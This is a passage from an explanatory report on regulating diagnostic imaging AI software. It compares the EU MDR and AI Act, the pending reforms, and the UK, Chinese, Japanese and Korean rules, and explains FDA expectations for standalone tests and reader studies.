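A manufacturer may also use clinical data from an equivalent device. This resembles the American comparison with a predicate, but the conditions are stricter. The two devices must be similar enough in their technical, biological and clinical characteristics that there is no clinically significant difference in safety or performance. For software, the technical comparison includes the algorithms. The manufacturer must also have sufficient access to data on the other device, which a competitor is unlikely to give. RevealDx could get clearance in the United States by comparing its nodule software with Optellum's, but in Europe it would struggle to use Optellum's clinical data.

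The flexible standard allows a notified body to ask for more evidence for a cancer detector than for a program that measures bone length. It also allows two notified bodies to reach different conclusions about the same product. The Commission's evaluation of the MDR found that notified bodies and national authorities do not apply the requirements consistently enough, and that reviews take longer when clinical evidence is incomplete or unevenly assessed. A CE mark shows that a notified body accepted the evidence, but not how much evidence there was.

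### How much the public can see

Very little of the file becomes public. Article 32 of the MDR requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for class III and implantable devices, and diagnostic imaging software is almost always in class IIa or IIb. The notified body keeps its assessment report confidential, and the clinical evaluation remains with the manufacturer and the authorities. Eudamed records each device's identity and certificate data, but not test results for ordinary diagnostic software.

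The instructions for use must describe the product's performance, and a hospital can ask the company for more information before buying. Some companies also publish studies, but outsiders cannot tell whether a published study is the one the notified body relied on, or whether a less favourable study exists. The American summary of eyonis LCS gives targets, results and confidence intervals, but European law would not require any such document for the same product in class IIb.

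The Commission has proposed narrowing the duty further, by limiting the summary to devices whose documentation the notified body must assess systematically. Manufacturers would no longer write a version for patients, and notified bodies would no longer validate the summary separately. The Commission justifies this by the cost of writing and updating the documents. The change would make little difference to imaging software, because hardly any of it has a public summary.

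### The AI Act's extra duties

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, covers AI in all industries and reserves most of its duties for "high-risk" systems. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by an EU law listed in the Act's Annex I, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. Annex I includes the MDR, so an AI device that a notified body must assess is high-risk. As the law firm Taylor Wessing points out, this includes the vast majority of AI-enabled devices and excludes only those that manufacturers may certify themselves.

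Rule 11 therefore determines the product's status under both laws. The label "high-risk" can be misleading, because it applies to class IIa programs, which are low to medium risk under the MDR.

Articles 9 to 15 contain the requirements for the system itself. The MDR already covers part of them.

| AI Act | Duty | Already in the MDR? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9 | Manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the product's life | Mostly. The MDR requires continuous risk management but does not mention fundamental rights. |
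| Article 10 | Control the quality of training, validation and test data, and examine them for bias | Only indirectly. The MDR has no specific rules on training data. |
| Article 11 | Keep technical documentation | Mostly. One file may serve both laws, with details on the AI added. |
| Article 12 | Build in automatic logs of events | No general equivalent. |
| Article 13 | Tell users what the system can do, how accurate it is and where it may fail | Mostly, through the instructions for use. |
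| Article 14 | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Partly, through requirements on usability and user error. |
| Article 15 | Achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Mostly. Protection against attacks such as poisoned training data is more specific. |

Article 14 of the AI Act would require the nodule detector's manufacturer to design it so that users stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough thought. Having a radiologist present would not be enough. Article 12 would require logs that help to trace a failure, for instance by recording which version processed a scan. Article 10 would require the company to examine whether its scans represent the patients on whom hospitals will use the product. A careful company already does these things, and a notified body may ask about them under the MDR's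 general requirements, but the AI Act would make them explicit duties.

Under Article 43(3), the notified body checks the AI requirements as part of the MDR assessment, so manufacturers would not need a separate approval and may combine the paperwork. But the notified body needs suitable AI expertise, and both it and the manufacturer need technical standards that explain what counts as compliance. Many of those standards do not exist yet.

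Under Article 26 of the AI Act, the hospital also has duties as the "deployer". It must follow the instructions for use, assign human oversight to competent people, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. The MDR deals mainly with manufacturers and has no comparable list for hospitals. Neither law makes the evidence for a device much more public. The AI Act's registration duty covers stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and policing, not medical devices that are high-risk under Article 6(1).

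### The delay to 2028

These duties do not yet apply. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them until 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

Article 113 of the original Act set 2 August 2027 as the starting date for Article 6(1) and the obligations that depend on it, so the delay is one year. MedTech Europe, the medical technology industry's trade association, gives the old date as 2 August 2026, which would make the delay two years. The 2026 date was the Act's general starting date and the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, for which the obligations now begin on 2 December 2027.

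The amendment also narrows the definition of "safety component". An AI function that only assists users or improves performance will not automatically count as one if its failure would create no risk to health or safety. This change does not affect the nodule detector, which is a product in its own right. A scanner function that predicts when the X-ray tube needs replacing might now fall outside the high-risk rules, provided that a wrong prediction endangers nobody. A reconstruction network would probably remain subject to them, since an error could hide disease.

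A third change allows the Commission to limit AI Act requirements where a sectoral law already imposes equivalent ones. White & Case describe the power as covering laws with AI-specific requirements. If that is the test, the Commission will have little basis for using the power for medical devices, because the MDR regulates software but has no chapter on AI. Until the Commission uses the power, manufacturers must prepare for both laws.

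Notified bodies can also apply once for designation under both laws, and certain existing bodies may assess high-risk AI for a transitional period while they wait for a decision.

Device makers had hoped for much more, namely a move from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The Act's requirements apply directly to products under the laws in Section A, which include the MDR. Almost none of the Act applies directly to products under the laws in Section B, such as those on aviation, and the EU writes AI requirements into the sectoral rules instead. On 26 March 2026, Parliament voted to move everything in Section A to Section B, as IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* explains. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted the Act to keep applying directly to medical devices alongside the MDR. According to MedTech Europe, the Council's position "ultimately prevailed"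 in the agreement of 7 May, although machinery got its own arrangement outside the full high-risk rules.

### The proposal to rewrite Rule 11

On 16 December 2025, the Commission had already proposed a second way to reach the same goal, a revision of the MDR (COM(2025) 1023). It did so because an evaluation had found unnecessary costs, administrative bottlenecks, legal uncertainty and delays before patients could use new devices, according to a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026).

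One part of the proposal would replace Rule 11 with the international grid, so the software's class would depend on its role and the seriousness of the situation. COCIR dislikes the wording and has proposed its own. The table simplifies the current rule, the proposed rule and COCIR's version, and it leaves out the current test for monitoring software.

| Class | Current Rule 11 | Commission's proposal | COCIR's main alternative |
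|---|---|---|---|
| III | Decisions could cause death or irreversible harm | Critical situation with a risk of death or irreversible harm | The same situation, without oversight by a health professional |
| IIb | Decisions could cause serious harm or surgery | Serious situation with a risk of serious harm or surgery, or software that drives care in a critical one | Serious situation, without oversight |
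| IIa | Other decisions on diagnosis or treatment | Non-serious situation, or software that drives care in a serious one or informs care in a critical or serious one | Critical or serious situation, with oversight |
| I | All other software | Everything else | Non-serious situation |

The Commission says the change lowers the class of some software. COCIR replies that no software could be in class I under the proposed text, because every disease is critical, serious or non-serious, and the proposal puts even non-serious situations in class IIa. When several parts of a rule apply, the software gets the highest class among them.

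COCIR is right if the proposed text is read literally, but the Commission probably means something else. In the original grid, the first entry for each level of seriousness refers to software that itself diagnoses or treats. If the same is true here, class I would still cover software that drives or informs care in non-serious situations. The proposed text does not say so, but lawmakers could make this clear by adding a few words.

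The nodule detector could arguably fall into any of three classes. It helps find early signs of a disease, which the international definitions treat as driving clinical management, and lung cancer is presumably a critical situation, so the detector would stay in class IIb. But the entry for class III, read literally, also covers it, because the output concerns a disease that can kill. And if the manufacturer described the product as only informing the radiologist, it could argue for class IIa. COCIR objects that the proposal would "turn a soft guidance concept into a hard legal fault line", since the choice of verb could decide whether some products need a notified body.

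COCIR would instead classify software by whether a health professional oversees its output. That would put the detector in class IIa, along with COCIR's example of software that helps radiologists find signs of colon cancer on CT. An authority can check how a product is used in daily work more easily than it can argue about "inform" and "drive". But the manufacturer also writes the statement that a professional will supervise the product, so it could use some of the same drafting tactics here.

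COCIR's definition of oversight is also broad. A doctor can review each result before anyone acts on it, or can monitor the product's performance over time, for example on a dashboard, without confirming individual results. Under the second arrangement, software could clear chest scans that no radiologist reads and still be in class IIa. COCIR insists that oversight must be "real and effective, not merely nominal or retrospective", but while a dashboard may well reveal that a product has begun to miss more cancers, it will not help the patients whose cancers were already missed. If lawmakers adopt this criterion, they should reserve the lower class for products whose output a professional checks before it affects the patient.

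### Lighter checks by notified bodies

For many imaging products, other parts of the proposal would matter more than their class. For class IIa and most class IIb devices, the notified body would read the file of one representative device for each category or group. It would read further files only if data from the market gave cause for concern, whereas it now continues to sample files in the years after certification. A company with twelve similar detectors might therefore have eleven whose files no outsider reads unless something goes wrong.

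The Commission would also abolish the five-year limit on certificates and replace renewal with periodic reviews proportionate to the risk. Notified bodies could audit remotely, could audit every two years instead of every year if no safety issues had arisen, and would need a reason to visit unannounced.

The rules on evidence would also loosen. Manufacturers could count studies of their device published in the scientific literature without peer review, rely more easily on an equivalent device, and in more cases use non-clinical data instead of clinical data. Bench tests may well be enough for a program that measures the width of a blood vessel, but the notified body would have to stop the manufacturer of a cancer detector from relying too heavily on the looser rules, and it would be reviewing fewer files.

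In return, the proposal tightens supervision of notified bodies. Teams with experts from the Commission and other member states would help monitor them at least every two years. National authorities would settle disputes between notified bodies and manufacturers, and small companies would pay lower fees. Better supervision could make decisions more consistent, which the current system needs, but it would not replace reading individual files.

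The European Commission estimates that its measures would save more than €3 billion a year across all medical devices and laboratory tests. It did not carry out a formal impact assessment because it considered the matter urgent and saw no viable alternatives. Companies and business associations sent 260 of the 427 responses to its call for evidence, and consumer organisations sent one. The savings estimate may be sound, but there is no matching estimate of the errors that lighter checks might let through.

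Clinicians in EANM also find certification "overly complex, time-consuming and expensive", particularly for software, although EANM supports a strong framework and credits the MDR with improving patient safety. The European Economic and Social Committee (2026), which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and civil society, welcomed the proposal by 191 votes to none, with four abstentions.

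### Should the AI Act apply directly?

The proposal would also move the MDR from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Articles 9 to 15 of the Act would then no longer apply directly to device makers. The Commission could instead write AI requirements under the MDR, "taking into account" those articles. Notified bodies would still need AI expertise.

MedTech Europe wants a single route to compliance. In *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, it defends Parliament's approach: "Manufacturers need legal certainty and an efficient system. Notified bodies need clear criteria." It adds that patients need assurance that AI tools meet robust requirements throughout their life. On this view, a company that must already prove its nodule detector safe under the MDR gains little from a second set of definitions, standards and guidance on the same risks.

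In recital 64 of the AI Act, Parliament and the Council argued for direct duties. They wrote that both the Act and sectoral law should apply to products such as medical devices because the sectoral law "does not deal with risks specific to AI systems". The Council still supported applying both in the 2026 negotiations, after Parliament had changed its position.

The MDR and the AI Act overlap a good deal. A company that complies with the MDR already does most of what the AI Act requires on risk management, documentation, instructions and accuracy, so industry's complaint about duplication is fair in those areas. The complaint is much weaker for training data and logs, because the MDR has no explicit rules on them.

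Whether Section B would preserve those duties depends on what the Commission does afterwards. Under its proposal, the Commission "may" lay down AI requirements "where needed", so it would have no obligation or deadline to do so. The articles it would take into account concern the system's design, not the hospital's duties under Article 26. Those duties would lapse for medical devices, and the MDR is poorly suited to recreating them. Lawmakers could meet most of these objections by allowing the move only once equivalent rules are in force. As the text stands, the case for keeping the direct duties is stronger.

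In early December 2026, COM(2025) 1023 is still a proposal. Parliament's public health committee has adopted a position that largely retains the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. On 25 November, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that Parliament would vote in December. The Council does not appear to have adopted a position. Parliament and the Council must both approve the proposal, so the committee's support does not settle the outcome, and the Council has already refused the move to Section B once this year.

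Until the two agree, the current Rule 11 applies and the AI Act's duties are still due to start applying on 2 August 2028. If a revision with the Section B clause takes effect before then, the Act's Articles 9 to 15 will never have applied directly to a medical device.

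## How do other governments regulate it?

The United Kingdom, China, Japan and South Korea treat diagnostic imaging software as a medical device and scrutinize riskier products more closely, but they judge risk very differently. The manufacturer of the nodule detector from the previous section could probably sell it in England after declaring that it meets the rules. In China, the same product would normally fall into the highest risk class and need the national regulator's approval.

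### Two sets of rules in the United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) oversees devices throughout the United Kingdom. Great Britain (England, Scotland and Wales) applies the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which put into British law the EU directives that came before the MDR. Northern Ireland instead follows the MDR, under the trade arrangements that the UK and the EU agreed after Brexit.

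In Great Britain, the maker of an ordinary class I device certifies the product itself and registers it with the MHRA. For higher classes, the maker needs a certificate from an approved body, the British counterpart of a notified body, before it can add the UKCA mark. Like the old directives, the British rules leave most software in class I. In 2025 the MHRA set up an independent commission on AI in healthcare. According to HTN, a health technology news site, the commission criticised the fact that manufacturers themselves declare many AI devices to be class I, so nobody else knows much about their risks and benefits. It thought some of these products may need more oversight before hospitals use them.

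The MHRA's main reform would not close this gap. In May 2026 the agency published draft regulations that would add cybersecurity requirements for software and allow predetermined change control plans. But most software would stay in class I, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations* (2026). The draft also appears to have no equivalent of the EU's Rule 11. LexBlog's *Draft UK Medical Device Amending Regulations* (2026) explains that the draft instead covers software in its general rules for active (powered) devices. Latham & Watkins expected the regulations to be adopted in December 2026 and take effect in June 2027.

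In Northern Ireland, as in the EU, the detector needs a notified body's certificate, and a British self-declaration is not enough. A hospital in Belfast can therefore count on an outside check, while a hospital in Liverpool can do so only if the product it buys also has a CE mark under the MDR.

### Britain's reliance on foreign approvals

More than 90% of the devices registered in Great Britain have a CE mark, according to the MHRA figure reported in EconoTimes' *UK Plans Indefinite Recognition for Eligible CE-Marked Medical Devices* (2026). Great Britain accepts these devices without reviewing them again, but their manufacturers must register them, follow British rules on monitoring after sale and, if based abroad, appoint a UK representative.

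Under current law, this acceptance ends in June 2030 at the latest, and by June 2028 for devices that still rely on the older directive. On 21 October 2026 the government announced that it would indefinitely accept devices that comply with the MDR. *UK government confirms indefinite EU CE mark recognition* (Law, 2026) reported that the decision effectively shelves the plan to make manufacturers of these devices obtain a separate British mark. Parliament still has to approve the change, and the MHRA wants it to do so before the 2028 deadline.

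The government had consulted the public first. Of 1,056 respondents, 608 supported indefinite recognition for every device covered by the proposal and 335 opposed it. Another 102 wanted to limit it to devices that Great Britain puts in the same risk class as the EU does, or a lower one. Seven of the nine patient groups that responded opposed broad recognition. The government's response records concerns about safety oversight and accountability without a British review.

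The objection about a missing British review has less force for diagnostic software, because the British route often involves no outside review either. A detector with a CE mark under the MDR has therefore probably had more scrutiny than one that its maker certified under British rules alone. The concern about accountability is harder to answer, because British voters have no say in EU law. If the EU adopts the proposal to have notified bodies read fewer files, products that reach British hospitals with a CE mark will also have had those lighter checks.

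The draft regulations would also let manufacturers use authorisations from the United States, Canada and Australia. A company would apply to an approved body for a Certificate of International Reliance, which would replace the UKCA mark, as Hogan Lovells' *UK medical devices reform* explains. Trust's *MHRA confirms international reliance routes, IVD changes, UDI approach* reports that the government dropped its initial plan to exclude software with 510(k) clearance.

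The check would be shorter than a full assessment. According to MHRA's *Questionnaire on the Impacts of The Medical Devices (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026), the approved body would confirm the foreign authorisation and the product's British risk class, and review the plan for monitoring the product after sale and any monitoring data from the past five years. For a product with 510(k) clearance, it would also check the comparison with the predicate against British rules on equivalence. For all software on this route, it would look for differences between the two countries that could make the product less safe or effective. A US product tested only on American patients could have trouble passing this last check, depending on how strictly approved bodies apply it.

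Class I software is eligible for the new route only if it has a measuring function. Manufacturers of other class I software can presumably self-declare as usual. If most diagnostic software stays in class I, the new route will matter less to it than the publicity suggests. The starting date is uncertain. Latham & Watkins expected 2028, while the MHRA promised in a press release that routes would be available from 2027.

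### The AI Airlock and the promised reforms

The MHRA has been testing its rules on real products in the AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox in which its staff work with developers to find where rules written for older technology fit AI badly. The pilot covered four products and ended in April 2025, and the second phase involved seven developers and three regulatory problems, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock* page. The reports on both phases are not formal guidance, so manufacturers cannot rely on them for what the law requires. The government has given the programme £1.2 million a year until 2029, according to Digital Health's *MHRA secures £3.6m to expand AI regulatory sandbox*.

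The commission's work may lead to larger changes. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) summarises the commission's proposals, which include staged authorisation. Hospitals would first use a new model under close supervision, and the manufacturer would get a fuller authorisation once the model had proved safe and effective in practice. The commission also wants the public to be able to look up safety information on individual AI devices, including incidents.

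The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). This commits it to act, but the 2002 regulations still apply for now. Staged authorisation would do little for products that makers can certify themselves, so its value depends on whether the government moves more diagnostic software out of class I.

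### China

China's National Medical Products Administration (NMPA) approves all class III devices, the highest of three classes, and all imported class II devices. Provincial authorities approve class II devices made in China. The NMPA's Center for Medical Device Evaluation carries out the technical review of applications to the agency.

China classifies this software mainly by the output it gives the doctor. Under the country's device classification catalogue, software that offers suggestions without a diagnostic conclusion is in class II, and software that automatically finds a lesion and gives a clear diagnostic prompt is in class III. Under guidance for AI that the NMPA added in July 2021, the class also depends on how well established the algorithm is. If an algorithm's safety and effectiveness in medicine are not yet well proven, software that uses it to identify lesions or judge their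 nature is in class III, and software that uses it only to process or measure data is in class II. If the algorithm is well established, the catalogue applies as usual.

In China, the nodule detector would therefore normally be in class III, even though a radiologist checks every mark. A program that measured the volume of a nodule the radiologist had already found could be in class II. The radiologist's check is a much stronger argument for a lower class in Europe than in China.

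Manufacturers of class III diagnostic software have usually run clinical trials in Chinese hospitals, but guidance from 2018 allows China's regulator to accept foreign trial data if the applicant shows that differences in patients and medical practice do not undermine the results. This can be hard to show for a nodule detector. Tuberculosis is more common in China than in the United States or western Europe, and it leaves scars in the lung that can look like tumours, so a program tested in Boston might raise more false alarms in Chengdu.

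A foreign manufacturer must go through the full Chinese review procedure even if another country has approved its device. It must normally also prove that its home country allows the product on the market, with an exception for innovative devices.

### Japan

In Japan, the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare approves devices, and the Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency (PMDA) reviews the applications. Private bodies instead certify many class II products for which the government has published a certification standard, such as general programs for viewing and processing images. New kinds of detection software generally have no such standard, so they need the ministry's approval.

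Japan puts most diagnostic imaging software in class II or III of its four device classes. To decide whether a program is a device, the ministry considers how much the output contributes to diagnosis or treatment and how much harm a malfunction could do. It does not regulate software that would pose only a class I risk. Japan and Great Britain both leave the lowest-risk software largely to its makers, but British class I includes many diagnostic programs that Japan would review.

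The PMDA does not always expect a new clinical trial. Under a 2021 notice, a manufacturer can test diagnostic software on existing medical images without following the full rules for clinical trials, if patients undergo no additional procedure for the study. Manufacturers can also use foreign data that meet Japanese standards and apply to Japanese patients. A foreign authorisation does not replace Japanese approval or certification.

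Japan was early to allow planned changes. Since September 2020, a system called IDATEN has let manufacturers ask the authorities to confirm a plan for future improvements. Once the authorities confirm it, the manufacturer can make a listed change after notifying them, instead of applying for a new approval. This suits software whose developer expects to retrain it on more scans. Great Britain's draft regulations would introduce a similar system, in which an approved body signs off the plan.

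### South Korea

South Korea regulates medical devices that use AI and other digital technology under a separate law, the Digital Medical Products Act, which took effect on 24 January 2025. It covers both standalone software and software that is part of a machine. Before then, the general Medical Devices Act governed these devices. The new law includes rules on cybersecurity and on evaluating products in actual use. It also lets the government certify companies with strong systems for managing software, and those companies may then have to submit less.

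Korea's Ministry of Food and Drug Safety (MFDS) regulates medical devices, which fall into four classes based on their purpose and potential for harm. The ministry approves the higher-risk devices, while a public institute certifies many class 2 products that resemble existing ones. Korean regulators have typically put software that marks suspicious areas in class 2 and software that helps diagnose a disease in class 3. The United States makes a similar distinction between CADe and CADx but puts both types in the same class.

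Korean guidance allows manufacturers to test diagnostic AI retrospectively on stored images, which is quicker and cheaper than following new patients. The ministry can consider foreign clinical data, but the company must show that they are reliable and relevant to Korean patients. As in Japan, the company needs local authorisation even if it holds approvals abroad.

### The international principles

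The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) brings together regulators from all four countries, as well as the United States, the EU and several other places. In January 2025 it published ten guiding principles for good machine learning practice, which build on a list that the American, Canadian and British regulators issued in 2021.

Several principles concern the evidence. Developers should evaluate the device on data that represent the intended patients, keep training and test data independent, and choose a suitable reference standard. They should also test the device under clinically relevant conditions and consider how well people perform when using it, not just how the model performs alone. For the nodule detector, independence would require at least that no patient's scans appear in both the training and test sets. Otherwise the software could score well partly because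 it was trained on scans of the same lungs.

The other principles cover the rest of a product's life. Developers should understand the intended use, involve people from different disciplines, follow good engineering and security practices, and choose a model that suits the data and the purpose. They should also give users clear information, monitor the product in use, and manage the risks of retraining.

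These principles are not binding, because the forum cannot make law or approve products. Each member decides whether to write them into its own rules. The principles also set no numerical requirements, so two regulators can both expect "representative" data while one accepts 300 scans from two hospitals and the other asks for a trial at several sites in its own country.

### One detector, several files

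The table compares the rules for the nodule detector. The classes are the likely ones, since the exact class depends on the manufacturer's claims.

| | Who reviews it | Likely class | Local clinical data | Foreign authorisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | Nobody before sale in class I; an approved body in higher classes | I | No general requirement | Accepts CE marks; plans to use US, Canadian and Australian decisions |
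| Northern Ireland | Notified body | IIa or higher | No general requirement | Follows the EU system, so needs a CE mark |
| China | NMPA | III of three | Usually, unless foreign data suit Chinese patients | No substitute for Chinese review |
| Japan | PMDA, for the ministry | II or III of four | Not always, but data must apply to Japanese patients | No substitute for Japanese review |
| South Korea | MFDS or a certifying institute | 2 or 3 of four | Not always, but data must be relevant to Korean patients | No substitute for Korean review |

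Manufacturers can reuse much of their work from one country to the next. Everywhere, they have to define the intended use, manage risks, document the software and run a quality system. One well-designed standalone test, with an independent set of scans and a sound reference standard, could support applications in all of these places.

The files would differ most in their clinical evidence. For the United States, the company would probably need a reader study showing that radiologists find more nodules with the software. For China, it should plan for a trial in Chinese hospitals. In Japan and South Korea, a test on stored scans may be enough, but if the company has only European or American scans, it would have to explain why its results apply there. Adding local scans may be the easiest way to do that. In Great Britain, the company might have nothing further to submit, either because it already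 has a CE mark or because the product is in class I.

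## How must a manufacturer show that diagnostic software works?

Manufacturers usually test diagnostic software on stored scans from patients whose diagnosis is already established. In a standalone test, the manufacturer compares the software's output with that diagnosis, called the reference standard, and no clinician takes part. In a reader study, clinicians read the same scans with and without the software, and the manufacturer measures whether it helped them.

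Two FDA documents together give a good idea of what a reviewer will look for. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) is the final guidance on reader studies for detection software (CADe). *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is draft guidance on AI devices of every kind and covers topics from training data to labelling.

### Separating test data from training data

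A developer normally divides its scans into three sets. The network learns from the training set, and the developer uses the tuning set to choose between versions and settings. The test set is used to measure the finished product's performance, and the development team should not see it. Many developers call the tuning stage "validation", but the FDA uses that word for confirming that a finished product meets the needs of its intended use. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that the agency wants companies not to use the word in the developers' sense in their applications.

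Randomly splitting one hospital's scans into development and test sets is not enough. If the hospital X-rays its sickest patients with a portable machine, a network may learn to recognise that machine's images instead of the disease, and it would still score well on the test scans because the same shortcut works there. The FDA therefore recommends in the draft that test scans generally come from sites not used in development. It suggests that three or more geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate, and favours a mix of settings, such as large academic hospitals and community ones.

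The scanners should also match current practice, and the company should report their makes, models and settings. The company may use foreign scans if it explains how the patients and medical practice compare with those in the United States. But the FDA warns that AI devices may need a higher proportion of American data than other devices, because they can be more sensitive to quirks in the data. At each site, the company can include every consecutive patient who meets the entry criteria, so that nobody can select patients for convenience.

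Some products automatically reject poor-quality images, which can make the software look more accurate than it is if the rejected images are in fact difficult cases. Suppose a test includes 100 diseased patients, and the software rejects 10 of their scans and finds the disease in 81 of the other 90. The company could report a sensitivity of 90%, but if it counts the rejected scans as misses, the figure falls to 81%. The FDA considers it good practice to check how many images the software rejects and to run this worst-case calculation.

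Test scans also lose value with repeated use. If a company tests a program, adjusts it and tests it again on the same scans, later versions may come to fit those particular scans, even if no developer has looked at them. In its reader-study guidance, the FDA discourages reuse when the algorithm is new or has had further training. A company that reuses scans anyway should take these precautions:

- draw the test cases at random from a collection that grows over time
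- limit how often it uses each case
- log every access to the data
- give developers only summary results
- report results separately for reused and new cases

A clearly higher score on the reused cases would suggest that the program has become tuned to them.

### Enriching the sample with diseased cases

If 0.5% of people who attend screening have cancer, a company would need scans from about 20,000 of them to include 100 cases of cancer. Most companies avoid this by enriching the sample, which means including a much higher share of diseased cases than doctors see in practice.

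In a standalone test, enrichment does not by itself distort sensitivity or specificity, because one uses only the diseased cases and the other only the healthy ones. But it greatly changes the positive predictive value, which is the share of alarms that are correct:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The table applies this formula to software with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

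| | Half of the cases diseased | 0.5% of the cases diseased |
|---|---:|---:|
| People tested | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| People with the disease | 5,000 | 50 |
| Correct alarms | 4,500 | 45 |
| False alarms | 500 | 995 |
| Positive predictive value | 90% | about 4% |

The software is equally accurate in both columns, but in screening, about 24 of every 25 alarms are false. A hospital should therefore ignore the predictive value from an enriched test and calculate its own from the prevalence among its patients. The FDA's draft includes a hypothetical summary for heart software with 87% sensitivity and 83% specificity. The summary gives a positive predictive value of 56%, which is correct if 20% of patients have the disease, as in the example's training data. At a prevalence of 2%, the positive predictive value would be under 10%.

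The kind of diseased case matters as well as the number. A sample full of large, obvious tumours will make almost any detector look good. A company can instead run a stress test, which includes more difficult cases than usual, such as small polyps for colon software. The FDA encourages stress tests because they need fewer cases and provide information about important subgroups. But if the software helps most with difficult cases, a stress test will exaggerate its benefit for ordinary patients. The agency advises against choosing cases according to how well the software handles them.

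### Setting the reference standard

The reference standard should match the task. For a nodule detector, it has to include the location of each nodule, and the company must also define what counts as a hit. The company could accept any mark that overlaps the nodule, or only a mark whose centre falls inside it. The first rule is looser and can give a higher sensitivity for the same set of marks.

If clinicians set the reference standard, the FDA wants to know how many took part, their qualifications, what information they had and how the company settled disagreements. These clinicians should not see the software's output or also be readers in the study. If three radiologists look for nodules and the company counts only those that at least two marked, some faint nodules will drop out of the reference standard. The software may well miss those too, so its sensitivity will look higher. Counting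 every nodule that any radiologist marked would keep the faint ones but include more mistakes. Either rule can be reasonable if the company chooses it before seeing the results and accounts for the experts' disagreement in its confidence intervals.

Leaving out patients with no confirmed diagnosis causes another error, called verification bias. Suppose 100 patients have cancer, but only the 80 whose scans looked suspicious to a radiologist had a biopsy. If the software flags 76 of those 80 and only 4 of the other 20, its true sensitivity is 80%. The measured sensitivity would be 95%, because the test omits the 20 patients without biopsies or counts them as healthy. Companies can reduce the problem by checking later scans or medical records of patients who seemed healthy at first.

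### Fixing the threshold and the goal in advance

The developer should use the tuning data to set the threshold for raising an alarm, then keep that threshold fixed during the test. Choosing the threshold that gave the best test results would fit the product to chance features of the test scans. In the draft, the FDA asks developers to explain how they set each threshold and to state which version of the model they tested. Reviewers can then check that nobody adjusted the product after seeing the results.

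The company should also state in advance its endpoints, the results that determine whether the study succeeds. A company that computes the AUC, the sensitivity, the specificity and a dozen subgroup results can usually find one that looks impressive. The FDA therefore recommends fixing the main endpoints, success criteria, sample size and statistical methods before the study begins, even if the scans already exist. If the study has several main endpoints, the plan should also limit the risk that one of them succeeds by chance.

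Companies often set a performance goal and require the lower end of a 95% confidence interval to exceed it. The FDA generally does not accept comparing only the observed result with the goal, because a small sample can produce a high result by chance.

Take a detector that finds 88 of 100 diseased cases when the goal is a sensitivity of 80%. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, gives the range of true sensitivities that are reasonably compatible with that result:

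(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed sensitivity (0.88), n is the number of diseased cases (100), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from 80.2% to 93.0%, so the detector narrowly meets the goal. If it had found 87 cases instead of 88, the interval would have started at 79.0%, and the detector would have failed.

A test this small is also risky for the manufacturer, because even a detector with a true sensitivity of 88% would have only about a 58% chance of passing. With 225 diseased cases, the chance would be about 90%. The maker of eyonis LCS had a much larger margin, since even the lower end of its interval for sensitivity was about ten percentage points above the target.

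Several findings from one patient are not independent cases. A program that finds one of a patient's nodules may be more likely to find the others, perhaps because the scan is unusually clear. If a company treats 300 nodules from 100 patients as 300 separate cases, its confidence interval will probably be too narrow. The FDA suggests methods that account for this, such as the bootstrap, which can estimate uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole patients at random from the sample. Precise results for each subgroup require a much larger sample.

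### Which software needs which test

The choice of test depends mainly on what the clinician does with the output. The table shows the usual pattern in the United States.

| Software | Usual main test | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Triage (CADt) | Standalone test | Sensitivity, specificity and time until the alert |
| Detection (CADe) and diagnosis (CADx) | Reader study, supported by a standalone test | Change in AUC, and sensitivity and specificity with and without the software |
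| Measurement | Standalone comparison with an accepted method | Size of errors, and agreement between repeated measurements |

Software that reconstructs or enhances images needs image-quality tests. The FDA's reader-study guidance formally covers only detection software, but makers of diagnosis software run similar studies because the regulation for their products also requires proof that the software improves readers' performance. The FDA treats the standalone test and the reader study as separate evidence in its companion document on 510(k) applications for detection software.

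Aidoc's BriefCase is triage software that was evaluated in a standalone test. One version flags chest X-rays that may show a pneumothorax, which is air around the lung that can make it collapse. RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI* lists results on 619 X-rays, 139 with the condition and 480 without. Sensitivity was 94.2% (95% confidence interval 89.9% to 97.8%), specificity was 90.8% (88.1% to 93.1%), and the software took 13.1 seconds to send an alert.

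The 13.1 seconds cover only the software's part of the work. How much sooner a radiologist opens the scan depends on staffing and on how the hospital handles alerts.

For measurement software, the company may also need to show that repeated measurements agree, both under the same conditions (repeatability) and under different ones, such as with another operator or device (reproducibility). Repeated CT scans would expose patients to extra radiation, so a company may scan a phantom instead, which is an artificial object with known dimensions.

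### Inside a reader study

The usual design is the multi-reader, multi-case study, in which several clinicians each read many cases. In the fully crossed version, every clinician reads every case both with and without the software. This version gives the greatest statistical power for a given number of cases.

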